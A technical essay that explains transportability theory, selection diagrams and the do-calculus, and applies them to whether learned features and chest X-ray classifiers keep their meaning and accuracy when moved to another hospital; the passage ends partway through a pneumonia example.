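# Using transportability theory to test whether learned features survive deployment shift

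## What would it mean for a learned feature to survive a change of setting?

Transportability theory is the part of causal inference that deals with applying a finding from one population to another. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed it with experiments in mind. For example, researchers measure the effect of a treatment in one city, and a health service in another city wants to know whether to expect the same effect. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) gives procedures that use a diagram of causes and effects to determine, before anyone looks at data, whether the first city's results can be used in the second.

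The same problem arises in machine learning when developers train a model on images from one hospital (the source) and another hospital (the target) installs it. Any difference between the two in how often particular images and diagnoses occur, or occur together, is a distribution shift. Such shifts can reduce accuracy. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison across four large chest X-ray collections in which no network design proved consistently robust. The name a researcher has given to some piece of the model's internal activity may also fail to carry over, because it too is a finding from one population.

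### A feature that fires on chest drains

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. Suppose an analyst finds an internal signal in a pneumothorax classifier that is strong on images with the disease and weak on the others, and labels it "pneumothorax", but the signal actually responds to drains. People at the source hospital might not notice the error, because drains and the disease so often appear together. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reported a drain in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in one public test set.

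Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built an extreme version of this case in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. Their training set held 576 X-rays with both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 with neither. They extracted 12,288 features from the activity of a pretrained image network and kept the 120 that best separated the two classes. An analyst going by correlation alone would be most tempted to name these features after the disease. A language model then examined what each of the 120 responded to and scored 24 of them at least 8 out of 10 for marking a tube, drain, catheter or line.

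The classifier was tested on patients in whom drain and disease varied separately. In the worst of the four combinations, it was right 33.3% of the time, worse than a coin toss. The same kind of classifier trained on balanced data reached 56.0%, so the drain accounts for much of the failure, but clearly not all of it.

Moving a model like this to a new hospital raises three questions. Does the model still get as many diagnoses right (accuracy)? Does the feature still respond to the concept in its label (tracking), where a concept is a thing in the world such as a collapsed lung? Does the feature still affect the model's output as it did before (use)?

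### Features and the methods that expose them

A learned feature is a measurable pattern in a model's internal activity, such as a single unit, a direction in the space of activations, or an output of a sparse autoencoder (described below). Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on what sparse autoencoders are good for, call a feature interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. This correspondence between a number and the world can fail if either one changes.

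Researchers have several ways of finding features and naming them:

- A heat map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to an output, or that most excited one unit.
- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a concept. If it succeeds, information about the concept is present at that point in the network. Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 of them at successive depths of a chest X-ray model.
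- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation x as a long list of numbers h, almost all of them zero, from which it can rebuild a close copy x̂. One common version minimizes ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where the second term penalizes non-zero entries. Each entry of h is a candidate feature.
- An edited image changes one thing in the picture, such as the background, so that researchers can compare the outputs before and after.
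- Activation patching does the same inside the model. It copies part of the activity from one image's run into another's and checks whether the output moves.

A sparse autoencoder's features have to be labelled separately because its training objective doesn't name them. Peng and colleagues explain that a language model usually does this by comparing inputs on which a feature is high with inputs on which it is low, then proposing what the first group has in common. If chest drains and collapsed lungs occur together in those inputs, the comparison can't show which of the two the feature tracks. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) lists a feature whose label includes both the treatment and the disease, "Detecting changes post chest tube removal, particularly pneumothorax assessment".

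### How accuracy, tracking and use come apart

A model's accuracy can fall sharply in a new setting even when it has learned a feature that still works there. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a classifier on pictures in which every waterbird stood in front of water and every landbird in front of land. On pictures with mismatched backgrounds, its accuracy for the worst group fell to 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same model scored about 94%. It had learned what the birds looked like, but in the mismatched pictures the background had more influence on its predictions than the bird did.

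Something similar happens with drains. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, measured a pneumothorax classifier by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without the disease. It was 0.995 on images where drain and disease agreed and 0.23 where they disagreed. Then they rescaled the scores separately for patients with and without drains, leaving the network alone, and the second figure rose to 0.73. Information about the disease must have been in the model for that to work. (The repair does require knowing who has a drain.)

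However, there may be no sound feature underneath. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) compared networks trained on clean data with networks trained on data containing a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in training but may not predict it elsewhere. The damage was spread throughout the network, and the deeper layers contributed mostly by losing the features that would have worked on clean data.

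The opposite case, good accuracy with bad tracking, is harder to notice. At a second hospital with the same treatment habits as the first, the drain classifier would keep its accuracy, but the label "pneumothorax" would still be wrong. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found a subtler example in skin cancer images. Nearly half of the benign training images showed a coloured patch on the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64% to 86%. Yet some of the units that the retrained model kept had heat maps that centred on the lesion when it appeared alone but moved to the patch when one was present. A researcher who named such a unit from patch-free images would call it a lesion detector, which would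 be wrong for images with a patch. Le and colleagues add that the heat maps may themselves be inaccurate, a reasonable concern about any result of this kind.

Whether a feature tracks a quantity is also separate from whether the network uses that feature. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that counts shapes in an image. In its final layers, a probe could read the total from the activity at a single shape's location with more than 90% accuracy, but patching that activity left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly at the same locations, yet patching there flipped the answer. This was one model on one artificial task, with no change of setting, so it shows only that tracking and use can differ. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, reached a compatible result for language models,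 where the features that best line up with a truth probe need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

With a linear final layer, like the one Fel and colleagues trained, a feature's use can't change between hospitals running the same software, because each unit of the drain feature adds the same amount to the score everywhere. The feature still detects drains and still affects the score in the same way, which is exactly why accuracy falls. In deeper parts of a network, use can change because the effect of one feature depends on what the others are doing, and a new setting changes the others. Some evidence suggests that use is the property to watch. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports that features with a causal role in a model's answers predicted whether those answers were correct more robustly than other features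 did.

### Causal diagrams

To say why a feature fails in one place and holds in another, one needs a way to write down what produces what. A causal diagram does this with nodes, which stand for variables, and arrows, which run from direct causes to their effects. For the X-ray case, let D be the disease, T the drain (the tube), I the image and F the feature:

D → T, D → I, T → I, I → F

Behind each variable is a mechanism, a function that gives the variable its value from its direct causes and from background factors U that the diagram leaves out:

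T = f_T(D, U_T)  
I = f_I(D, T, U_I)  
F = g(I)

The first function is the hospital's treatment practice, and the second covers anatomy, positioning and the scanner. We don't need to know their exact form. Much of what the diagram assumes is in its missing arrows. For example, the lack of a direct arrow from D to F represents the assumption that disease affects the feature only through the image. Pearl and Bareinboim assume that each mechanism is separate and stays the same unless someone intervenes on it.

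The third function, g, is the network itself, which stays exactly the same when the model is installed elsewhere. So if F stops tracking the disease at the new hospital, the cause must be a difference in treatment practice, in how images are produced, or in which patients come in.

Sometimes two variables share a cause that nobody recorded. Very ill patients are more likely to have a drain, and staff are more likely to X-ray them in bed with a portable machine. If the records don't include severity, a double-headed arrow between drain and machine (T ↔ M) marks it as an unmeasured common cause.

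### Seeing and setting

Finding a drain in a patient is different from putting one there. Take 1,000 imaginary patients, of whom 100 have a collapsed lung. Eighty of those 100 have a drain, as do 20 of the other 900, for unrelated reasons. Among the 100 patients seen with a drain, 80 have the disease:

P(D = 1 | T = 1) = 80/100 = 0.80

Now imagine that doctors insert a drain in everybody. In the diagram no arrow runs from drain to disease, so the number of collapsed lungs stays at 100 in 1,000:

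P(D = 1 | do(T = 1)) = 100/1,000 = 0.10

The do-operator represents setting a variable. The operation do(T = 1) replaces the function f_T with T = 1 and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. In the diagram, this removes the arrows into T.

Suppose that a second hospital has the same patients but takes most of its X-rays before treatment, so that only 10 of the 100 patients with a collapsed lung have a drain in the picture. The other 900 patients are as before. Of the 30 patients with a visible drain, 10 now have a collapsed lung (33%). Of the 970 without one, 90 do (about 9%), compared with 20 of 900 (about 2%) at the first hospital. Only the mechanism f_T changed, and this altered the probability of disease both with and without a visible drain, but the probability of disease when T is set by intervention is still 0.10.

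The same distinction between observing a variable and setting it applies to the model. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines a classifier as using a variable if setting that variable to different values changes the distribution of its output. Probing only observes the network, while image editing changes its input and activation patching changes its internal activations. In *Position*, which argues for stating claims about model internals in causal language, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) checked 186 such claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their methods support.

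### Reading independence from a diagram

A diagram also implies which variables should be unrelated once others are known. The rule for finding them is called d-separation, and three small patterns are enough to explain it.

In a chain, one variable affects another through a third. If the feature responds only to drains, the chain is D → T → F, leaving out the image. Disease and feature are correlated, but among patients who all have drains, or who all lack them, the feature carries no further information about disease, because conditioning on T blocks the path. Our analyst can therefore catch the wrong label without leaving the source hospital, by checking whether the feature still separates sick from well among patients with drains. This check needs patients who break the pattern, and the training set of Fel and colleagues has none, so the check is impossible there.

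A fork has a common cause in the middle, as in machine ← severity → drain. The machine and the drain are correlated although neither affects the other. Conditioning on severity removes the correlation, but this is possible only if severity was recorded. Such a path could leave traces in an image, such as printed text. Another feature that Fel and colleagues found responds to the words "portable" and "upright" at the top border.

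A collider is a common effect of two variables, and conditioning on it, or on anything it causes, opens the path between them instead of blocking it. Suppose pneumothorax and pneumonia occur independently in the population and either can lead a doctor to order a chest X-ray: pneumothorax → X-ray ← pneumonia. Without conditioning, the path is blocked. But among people who had an X-ray, ruling out pneumonia makes pneumothorax more likely, because something prompted the scan. Every collection of chest X-rays conditions on this collider, since it contains only people who had an X-ray.

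A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no direct or indirect effects in Z. If Z blocks every path between two variables, Z d-separates them, and they are independent given Z whatever the functions behind the arrows. If any path is open, they may be dependent or independent given Z.

Transportability theory marks each mechanism in a diagram like this one that may differ between source and target, then applies the same rule. Joshi and colleagues list as an open problem whether the theory's criteria could predict where an edit to a model will keep working before anyone makes the edit. The corresponding question for features is whether knowing how two settings differ lets people tell, before deployment, which of a model's features will fail. For example, they might know that two hospitals differ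 in when they insert drains but not in how their scanners work.

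## How does a selection diagram decide whether a finding carries over?

Advice on applying a study's results elsewhere used to consist mostly of "threats to validity", descriptions of what might go wrong. In *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2011) looked instead for "licensing assumptions", conditions that would guarantee the transfer if they were true. Their longer 2014 paper suggests that researchers had produced few of these because citing threats makes a researcher look careful, whereas stating an assumption invites others to think of cases in which it fails. Stating such assumptions precisely also requires a formal language for describing how two populations differ.

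A selection diagram is a causal diagram with a small addition. In the basic problem, researchers can run experiments in the source but can only observe the target, and they want to know what result an experiment in the target would produce.

### Marking where two populations differ

Let M be the causal model of the source and M* that of the target, and suppose that both have the same causal diagram G. (An asterisk marks anything that belongs to the target, so P is a probability in the source and P* one in the target.) The selection diagram D contains:

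- every arrow in G
- an extra arrow S_i → V_i for each variable V_i whose mechanism might differ, meaning that f_i ≠ f_i* or P(U_i) ≠ P*(U_i)

The second condition covers a difference in the function that produces the variable and a difference in the background factors that feed into it. The S nodes aren't ordinary variables that someone could measure in a patient. They work like a switch between the populations, with s* as the setting for the target:

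P*(v | do(x)) = P(v | do(x), s*)

A selection diagram represents both populations in one graph and uses the variable S to switch between them. If the outcome is independent of S given the other variables we condition on, the source result holds in the target. We can check for that independence with d-separation.

A variable can be distributed differently in the two populations without having its own S arrow. If one city's residents are older than another's, they will also have more heart disease, but only age gets an S arrow, provided that age leads to heart disease in the same way in both cities.

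The word "might" in the definition means that an arrow from S allows for a difference of any size, including none. A missing arrow is a stronger assumption, because it means that a mechanism is the same in both populations. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, compare these missing arrows to those of an ordinary causal diagram, which make it possible to learn about effects from observational data. Mehrotra, Glymour and colleagues (2019), in *Variable selection for transportability*, also describe leaving out an S node as a stronger assumption than including one. But a cautious analyst can't put S arrows everywhere, because then no mechanism could be assumed to be the same in both populations, and nothing learned in the source could be applied to the target.

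### From Los Angeles to New York

Pearl and Bareinboim's main example is a randomized trial in Los Angeles. Researchers estimate the effect of a treatment X on an outcome Y in each age group Z, and they want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. Age affects both who seeks treatment and how well people do, so the selection diagram is:

Z → X, Z → Y, X → Y, S → Z

No S arrow points at Y, so the diagram contains the assumption that people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities. The effect in New York is then an average of the age-specific results from Los Angeles, weighted by New York's ages:

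P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

An equation like this, which combines source results with target observations, is a transport formula. Here are some invented numbers to put through it:

| Age group | Share of Los Angeles | Share of New York | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 70% | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| 60 and over | 30% | 60% | 40% | 30% |

If everyone in Los Angeles received the treatment, 68% would recover (0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.40). In New York, 56% would (0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.40). The same calculation for untreated people gives 44% and 38%, so the treatment adds 24 percentage points in Los Angeles but only 18 in New York.

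Demographers have used this kind of weighting, called standardization, for about a century. What the diagram adds is a way to tell when it is wrong. Keep every number in the table, but suppose that the rows are now people with high and low language skill, because the researchers had no record of anyone's age. Skill has no effect on treatment or recovery and is correlated with them only because age influences all three. Suppose also that the two cities have the same mix of ages and that New Yorkers simply score lower at any given age. The S arrow still points at Z, but the rest of the diagram has changed:

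age → Z, age → X, age → Y, X → Y, S → Z

Since the cities differ only in something that has no influence on recovery, the result from Los Angeles applies as it stands:

P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x))

The right answer for New York is now 68%, but the weighted average gives 56%. They differ because a New Yorker with a low score is likely to be younger than someone in Los Angeles with the same score, so the 40% recovery rate for low scorers in Los Angeles doesn't apply to those in New York.

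New Yorkers might instead really be older, with skill depending on age exactly as it does in Los Angeles. Then 68% is wrong because age affects recovery, and 56% is generally wrong too because each skill level contains a different mix of ages in the two cities. Without age records, no formula can give the right answer from these data.

Nothing in the table distinguishes these cases. Bareinboim and Pearl note that even if researchers had the complete joint distribution of treatment, outcome and Z in both cities, the correct formula would still depend on the causal process that generated the data. Pearl and Bareinboim also give two selection diagrams that no data could tell apart, one that permits transport and one that rules it out.

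In the last example, Z is a biomarker such as cholesterol, which the treatment changes and which then affects the outcome. The treatment also acts on the outcome directly, some unmeasured factor influences both treatment and outcome, and the cities differ in how the marker responds to treatment:

X → Z, Z → Y, X → Y, X ↔ Y, S → Z

The transport formula becomes:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

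The weights are now the shares of treated New Yorkers at each marker level, rather than the shares of New Yorkers in general. Suppose treated patients recover 90% of the time if their marker is low and 50% of the time if it is high. If treatment leads to a low marker in 80% of patients in Los Angeles but only 50% in New York, the recovery rate under treatment is 82% in Los Angeles and 70% in New York.

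Researchers can estimate P*(z | x) by observing New Yorkers who already take the drug, without running a trial there. This works only because the diagram has no unmeasured common cause of X and Z. If healthier people were more likely to take the drug and also had lower markers, the observed marker levels would reflect who takes the drug as well as its effect. In that case, Pearl and Bareinboim suggest a second randomized experiment to measure P*(z | do(x)) directly.

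### Deriving the formulas

Each of these formulas follows from the do-calculus, a set of three rules that Pearl published in 1995 for rewriting probabilities that contain the do-operator. Each rule applies only when a d-separation holds in a version of the diagram with some arrows removed. In the rules, X, Y, Z and W can be any non-overlapping sets of variables.

- **Rule 1, dropping an observation:** P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z after we remove the arrows into X.
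- **Rule 2, exchanging setting for observing:** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z after we remove the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
- **Rule 3, dropping an intervention:** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z after we remove the arrows into X and the arrows into those members of Z that have no direct or indirect effect on W once the arrows into X are gone.

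Researchers usually use these rules to eliminate the do-operator so that they can estimate an effect from purely observational data. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) explains that transport instead requires separating the do-operator from S. Researchers can estimate a term that contains do but not S from the source experiment, and a term that contains S but not do from observations of the target. A term with both would require an experiment in the target, which they are trying to avoid.

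A causal relation is transportable if the source's observations and experiments, together with the target's observations, fix its value in the target under every pair of models that fits the selection diagram. There are two simple cases:

- It is trivially transportable if the target's observations are enough by themselves. For example, with X → Y ← S and no hidden common cause, P*(y | do(x)) is just P*(y | x), and the source experiment contributes nothing.
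- It is directly transportable if it has the same value in both populations, like the effect in the language example.

To find out whether a relation is directly transportable within groups, we look for a set of variables that cuts the outcome off from S. A set Z is S-admissible if X and Z together d-separate Y from S in D after we remove the arrows into X. The theorem is that if Z is S-admissible, the effect of X on Y at each value of Z is the same in the source and the target. The proof takes two lines:

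P*(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), z, s*)  (by the definition of S)  
= P(y | do(x), z)  (by Rule 1, with S as the observation dropped)

To get the overall effect when the treatment doesn't influence Z, we average over Z:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s*) P(z | do(x), s*)  
= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

S-admissibility removes s* from the first factor, and Rule 3 removes do(x) from the second because giving people a treatment doesn't change their age. The result is the age formula.

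In the age diagram, where Z is age, the path S → Z → Y is open until we condition on Z, so age is S-admissible. In the language diagram, where Z is skill, the collider at Z already blocks the path S → Z ← age → Y, so the empty set is S-admissible and no weighting is necessary. Conditioning on skill would open the path, so the skill-specific results don't carry over even though the overall result does.

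An S arrow that points only at the treatment, X, never affects whether the treatment's effect carries over, because the test removes all arrows into X. For example, two cities may prescribe a drug very differently, but randomization in the trial already broke the link between prescribing habits and the outcome.

For variables that the treatment does affect, such as the biomarker, Pearl and Bareinboim give a recursive test. The effect of X on Y is transportable if any of these conditions holds:

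1. It is trivially transportable.
2. Some S-admissible set Z exists, possibly affected by X, and the effect of X on Z is transportable.
3. Some set W, together with S, d-separates X from Y in D, and the effect of X on W is transportable.

Conditions 2 and 3 each replace one transportability problem with another that concerns variables closer to the treatment, so the process has to end. In the biomarker example, Z is S-admissible, and the effect of X on Z is trivially transportable because no unmeasured variable influences both. Condition 2 therefore gives the formula with P*(z | x).

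The recursive test can also save work. Suppose that a treatment acts on W, which acts on Z, which acts on the outcome, and that the populations differ only in how Z responds to W. The formula for one such diagram is:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) Σ_w P(w | do(x)) P*(z | w)

Only P*(z | w) needs to be measured in the target. In a larger example with seven variables, the formula leaves out two, so nobody needs to collect data on them in the source or the target.

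### When no formula exists

If the recursive test fails, the effect may still be transportable, because the test misses some valid cases. *Transportability of Causal Effects* (2012) gave a necessary and sufficient condition for transportability. A year later, Bareinboim and Pearl published a full algorithm, sID, and proved it complete, meaning that if sID fails, no transport formula for the effect exists. They also proved that the three rules of the do-calculus are enough to derive every transport formula.

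The algorithm splits a diagram into groups of variables connected by unmeasured common causes. For each group, it checks whether researchers can take the relevant quantity unchanged from the source experiment or compute it from observations of the target. It reports failure if neither is possible for a group.

The smallest diagram that defeats it has a treatment, an outcome, a hidden common cause of the two and an S arrow into the outcome:

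X → Y, X ↔ Y, S → Y

Bareinboim and Pearl prove that no formula exists here by constructing two models that agree on all the available data but disagree about the answer. In their example, a hidden coin flip U determines whether a patient takes the treatment X, so that X = U. In the source, patients recover only if X and U differ, so none recover when they choose their own treatment, while half recover in each arm of a trial. In the target, where patients choose for themselves, all of them recover. This could be because patients there recover when X and U agree, or because they recover no matter what. If doctors gave everyone in the target the treatment, half would recover under the first explanation and all would under the second. Data from more patients wouldn't show which explanation is right, because both models produce the same observations.

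This pattern is the simplest case of a structure called an s-hedge. An s-hedge for a version of an effect with fewer treatments or outcomes doesn't always prevent the full effect from being transported, although the 2013 paper states that an effect is transportable exactly when the diagram has no s-hedge for it or for any such version. *When does the ID algorithm fail?* (Shpitser, 2023) gives a counterexample to the matching claim about ordinary identification, the problem of computing an effect from observations of a single population. In its diagram, the joint effect of two treatments can be computed even though a hedge prevents computing the effect of one of them alone. The counterexample applies to transport too, because with an S arrow into every variable, transport reduces to ordinary identification. The algorithms remain correct, so it is better to run the algorithm on the exact effect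 of interest than to search the diagram for s-hedges.

### From effects to predictions

These theorems are about interventions, but a classifier relies on an observational relation, the probability of a label given some features. Pearl and Bareinboim addressed this case in 2011 under the name observational transportability. Because the question contains no do-operator, the do-calculus is no longer useful, and we use the independencies in the selection diagram to decide whether the relation carries over.

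In some cases a developer can rebuild a classifier for a new site without any new labels. Suppose that a background factor A influences a second factor B, that B influences the label L, that L and A both influence a test result R, and that the two sites differ only in how B depends on A. Then the joint distribution at the new site is:

P*(a, b, l, r) = P(a) P*(b | a) P(l | b) P(r | l, a)

Only one factor has changed, so the developer can measure A and B at the new site, reuse the other factors from the source, and compute P*(l | r) without any labels or test results from the new site.

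This procedure produces a different classifier for each site. A developer who wants to install the same model everywhere needs something stricter, a relation that holds in the target without adjustment. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, call this stability and describe it as the predictive counterpart of direct transportability. For an outcome Y and a set of features Z, the condition is:

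P(y | z) = P(y | z, s)

P(Y | Z) is guaranteed to be the same in both environments if Z d-separates Y from the S nodes in the selection diagram. This test resembles S-admissibility, but it removes no arrows from the diagram. A stable predictor models a relation that passes this test, so what it has learned about the outcome doesn't depend on any S node.

Keeping all the arrows makes a large difference, as an example from Subbaswamy and colleagues shows. A model diagnoses lung cancer T from chest pain C and aspirin use A. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking K, which nobody recorded, raises the risk of cancer, and it also raises the risk of heart disease, for which doctors prescribe smokers aspirin. Hospitals differ in how readily they prescribe it:

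K → T, K → A, T → C, A → C, S → A

The effect of aspirin on chest pain is directly transportable, since the only S arrow points at the treatment. The diagnosis, however, is unstable. Aspirin use is a collider on the path T ← K → A ← S, so conditioning on it makes cancer depend on the hospital. Conditioning on chest pain does the same, because chest pain is an effect of aspirin use. In this diagram the only stable choice is to use no features at all and predict the average rate of cancer for everyone. (Subbaswamy and colleagues propose a less drastic remedy, the graph surgery estimator, which predicts from an interventional distribution.)

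Similarly, in the chest-drain example, a change in treatment practice altered the probability of disease given a visible drain, but not the probability of disease after inserting a drain in everyone.

Recording one more variable can sometimes restore stability. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions and the Tradeoff Between Stability and Performance* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) discusses a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The hospital had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. The developers wanted to use the model to decide whom to admit, and the apparent benefit of asthma would have been dangerously misleading for patients not yet admitted. If the data had included intensive care, the probability of death given pneumonia, asthma and intensive care would have been stable under changes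 in admission policy.

But recording more variables doesn't help if S points at the outcome. No set of features can then separate S from the outcome, so the diagram offers no stable predictor of this kind. Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy, as the cancer example shows. Subbaswamy and colleagues found that an unstable model can do better on average when shifts are small, while a stable one protects against the worst case.

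### What the theory takes for granted

A selection diagram requires both populations to have the same causal diagram. The theory can still handle an arrow that exists in the source but not in the target, because an S node can switch it off. In their 2014 paper, Pearl and Bareinboim set aside harder cases, such as an arrow that points the opposite way in the other population.

A more serious requirement is knowing where the S arrows go. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that this takes more knowledge than drawing either population's diagram alone. Data from the two populations can't always supply that knowledge. A change in one mechanism affects everything downstream, so many variables will look different even if only one S arrow is correct. Two populations can even produce identical data while their mechanisms differ. Pearl and Bareinboim defend the method on the grounds that it makes these assumptions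 visible, so people can argue about them.

The S nodes represent differences between the causal mechanisms of the two populations, not differences in how researchers picked their samples. Selection bias is a separate problem and has its own diagrams, in which arrows point towards the selection node. This limits how far selection diagrams apply to X-ray collections, which are selected samples.

The proofs assume that the probabilities are known exactly, as if from unlimited data. With real samples, a correct formula may be impossible to use. If New York has patients over 90 and the Los Angeles trial had none, the age formula needs a recovery rate that nobody measured. In *Symmetries and Causality*, Rabel and Runge (2026) describe an extreme case with measurements from many river sites at many times, where one mechanism varies by site and another by time. Conditioning on both site and time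 gives a correct formula, but each combination has exactly one data point. They propose learning each mechanism from all the data that share it, then combining the two.

In simulations by Mehrotra and colleagues, every S-admissible set gave unbiased estimates. Adding variables that differed between the populations without affecting the outcome made the estimates noisier, while adding causes of the outcome made them more precise.

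Some of the theory's conditions are stricter than a particular application needs. Pearl and Bareinboim describe their results as a worst-case analysis, because any variable might change the effect of any other. Adjusting for an S-admissible set lets the whole distribution of outcomes under each treatment carry over, but a health service may care only about the difference a treatment makes. Mehrotra and colleagues give the example of an invented Finnish trial that someone wants to apply in the United States. Blood pressure and a gene variant both affect cognitive decline and both differ between the countries, so an S-admissible set must include them. But in their model the gene adds the same risk with or without treatment, so adjusting for blood pressure alone gives the correct risk difference. Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2019) note in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for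 standardizing causal effects to a target population* that medical researchers usually assume only that a measure such as the risk ratio is the same among similar patients. This assumption is weaker than equal outcome distributions, but they add that convincing arguments for it are also hard to find.

The original theory gives a yes or a no for one question at a time. Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, point out that this is little help when the answer is no, or when there are no target data to put into the formula. They compute intervals that contain the target's value as long as the mechanisms haven't shifted by more than a stated amount. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) applies the theory to a classifier's expected loss in a new setting. Other work reduces the need for a diagram. Jalaldoust and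 Bareinboim (2025), in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, learn separate modules from source data and use a few labelled target examples to find a combination that works in the target, without needing the causal structure to be specified. The error they can guarantee depends on the size of the smallest combination that would work.

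## What does such a diagram say about a chest X-ray model moved to another hospital?

To draw a selection diagram for an X-ray classifier, we first have to decide which way the arrow runs between the image and the label. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes causal tasks, where a model predicts an effect from its cause, from anticausal tasks, where it predicts a cause from its effect. Reading handwritten digits is anticausal, because the digit the writer intended caused the shape on the page.

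The causal direction affects which probabilities are likely to stay the same in a new setting. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism producing an effect is independent of how common the cause is, so P(effect | cause) can stay the same while P(cause) changes. An anticausal classifier estimates P(cause | effect), which depends on both probabilities through Bayes' rule, so its predictions can become wrong even if the disease still produces the same images.

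Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest distinguishing causal from anticausal tasks by asking whether digitally editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. Such an edit could change the outline that a radiologist draws around a tumour, so predicting outlines is a causal task. Predicting skin cancer from a photograph is anticausal if the label comes from a biopsy, which the edit could not affect, but causal if the label is a dermatologist's visual judgement of "benign" or "suspicious".

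Many chest X-ray labels come from radiology reports, and these labels don't fit neatly into either category because the radiologist writes the report after looking at the image but may also know the patient's blood test results. Castro and colleagues accept that such cases may have no single right answer and ask researchers to state which structure they assume.

### Five ways for two hospitals to differ

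Castro and colleagues add a variable Z for the patient's real anatomy, which nobody observes directly. The image X is an imperfect measurement of it, and Y is the label:

Causal: Z → X → Y  
Anticausal: Y → Z → X

Adding an S arrow to one variable at a time gives five types of shift:

| Shift | Task | S arrow | What changes | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Causal | S → Z | P(Z) | Patients' ages or diets |
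| Annotation | Causal | S → Y | P(Y ∣ X) | Labelling policy, annotators' experience |
| Prevalence | Anticausal | S → Y | P(Y) | How common the disease is |
| Manifestation | Anticausal | S → Z | P(Z ∣ Y) | How the disease shows in the body |
| Acquisition | Either | S → X | P(X ∣ Z) | Scanner, resolution, protocol |

A classifier needs P(Y | X) to stay the same. It does under population shift, because conditioning on X blocks the path S → Z → X → Y. Castro and colleagues add that the training images must cover the kinds of patient found at the new hospital.

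A new scanner leaves P(Y | X) unchanged in the causal diagram, because a person labeling by eye would give the same pixels the same label whichever machine produced them. In the anticausal diagram, X is a collider between anatomy and S, so conditioning on the image makes the disease depend on the hospital.

Prevalence shift is the easiest of the anticausal shifts to repair. If the new rate of disease is known, perhaps from an epidemiological study, Bayes' rule gives the corrected prediction:

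P*(y | x) = P(x | y) P*(y) / Σ_y′ P(x | y′) P*(y′)

Correcting for annotation shift usually requires relabeling images, and correcting for manifestation shift requires strong assumptions about what has changed. For example, Schölkopf and colleagues consider mechanisms whose function stays the same while only the random noise differs, but an S arrow can't show which of the two changed. For acquisition shift, developers try to make images from different scanners look alike, but Castro and colleagues warn that this can do harm if prevalence also differs.

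Choosing the wrong repair can be worse than doing nothing. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that correcting for prevalence when the images have changed may badly damage calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual rates. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the input data differ and reweight the patients, but this helps little because the hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient and need calibrating. Butler and colleagues add that several things usually shift at once in healthcare.

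The way researchers choose images for a dataset can produce the same effects as some of these shifts. Castro and colleagues note that choosing by diagnosis alone has the same effect as a prevalence shift. The effect of choosing by both diagnosis and image is harder to correct, because inclusion in the dataset is then a collider.

### A diagram for pneumonia

Diagnosing pneumonia from an X-ray is an anticausal task if "pneumonia" means the disease itself. The disease (D) often produces an opacity (O), a pale patch where the lung should look dark. Acquisition (A) covers the scanner and the staff's routines, and it leaves site marks (M) on the image, such as printed text or the metal token that technicians use to show left and right. Suppose that two hospitals differ in how common pneumonia is and in how they take X-rays:

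S → D → O  
S → A → M

A single S node has both arrows because both represent the same switch from one hospital to the other.

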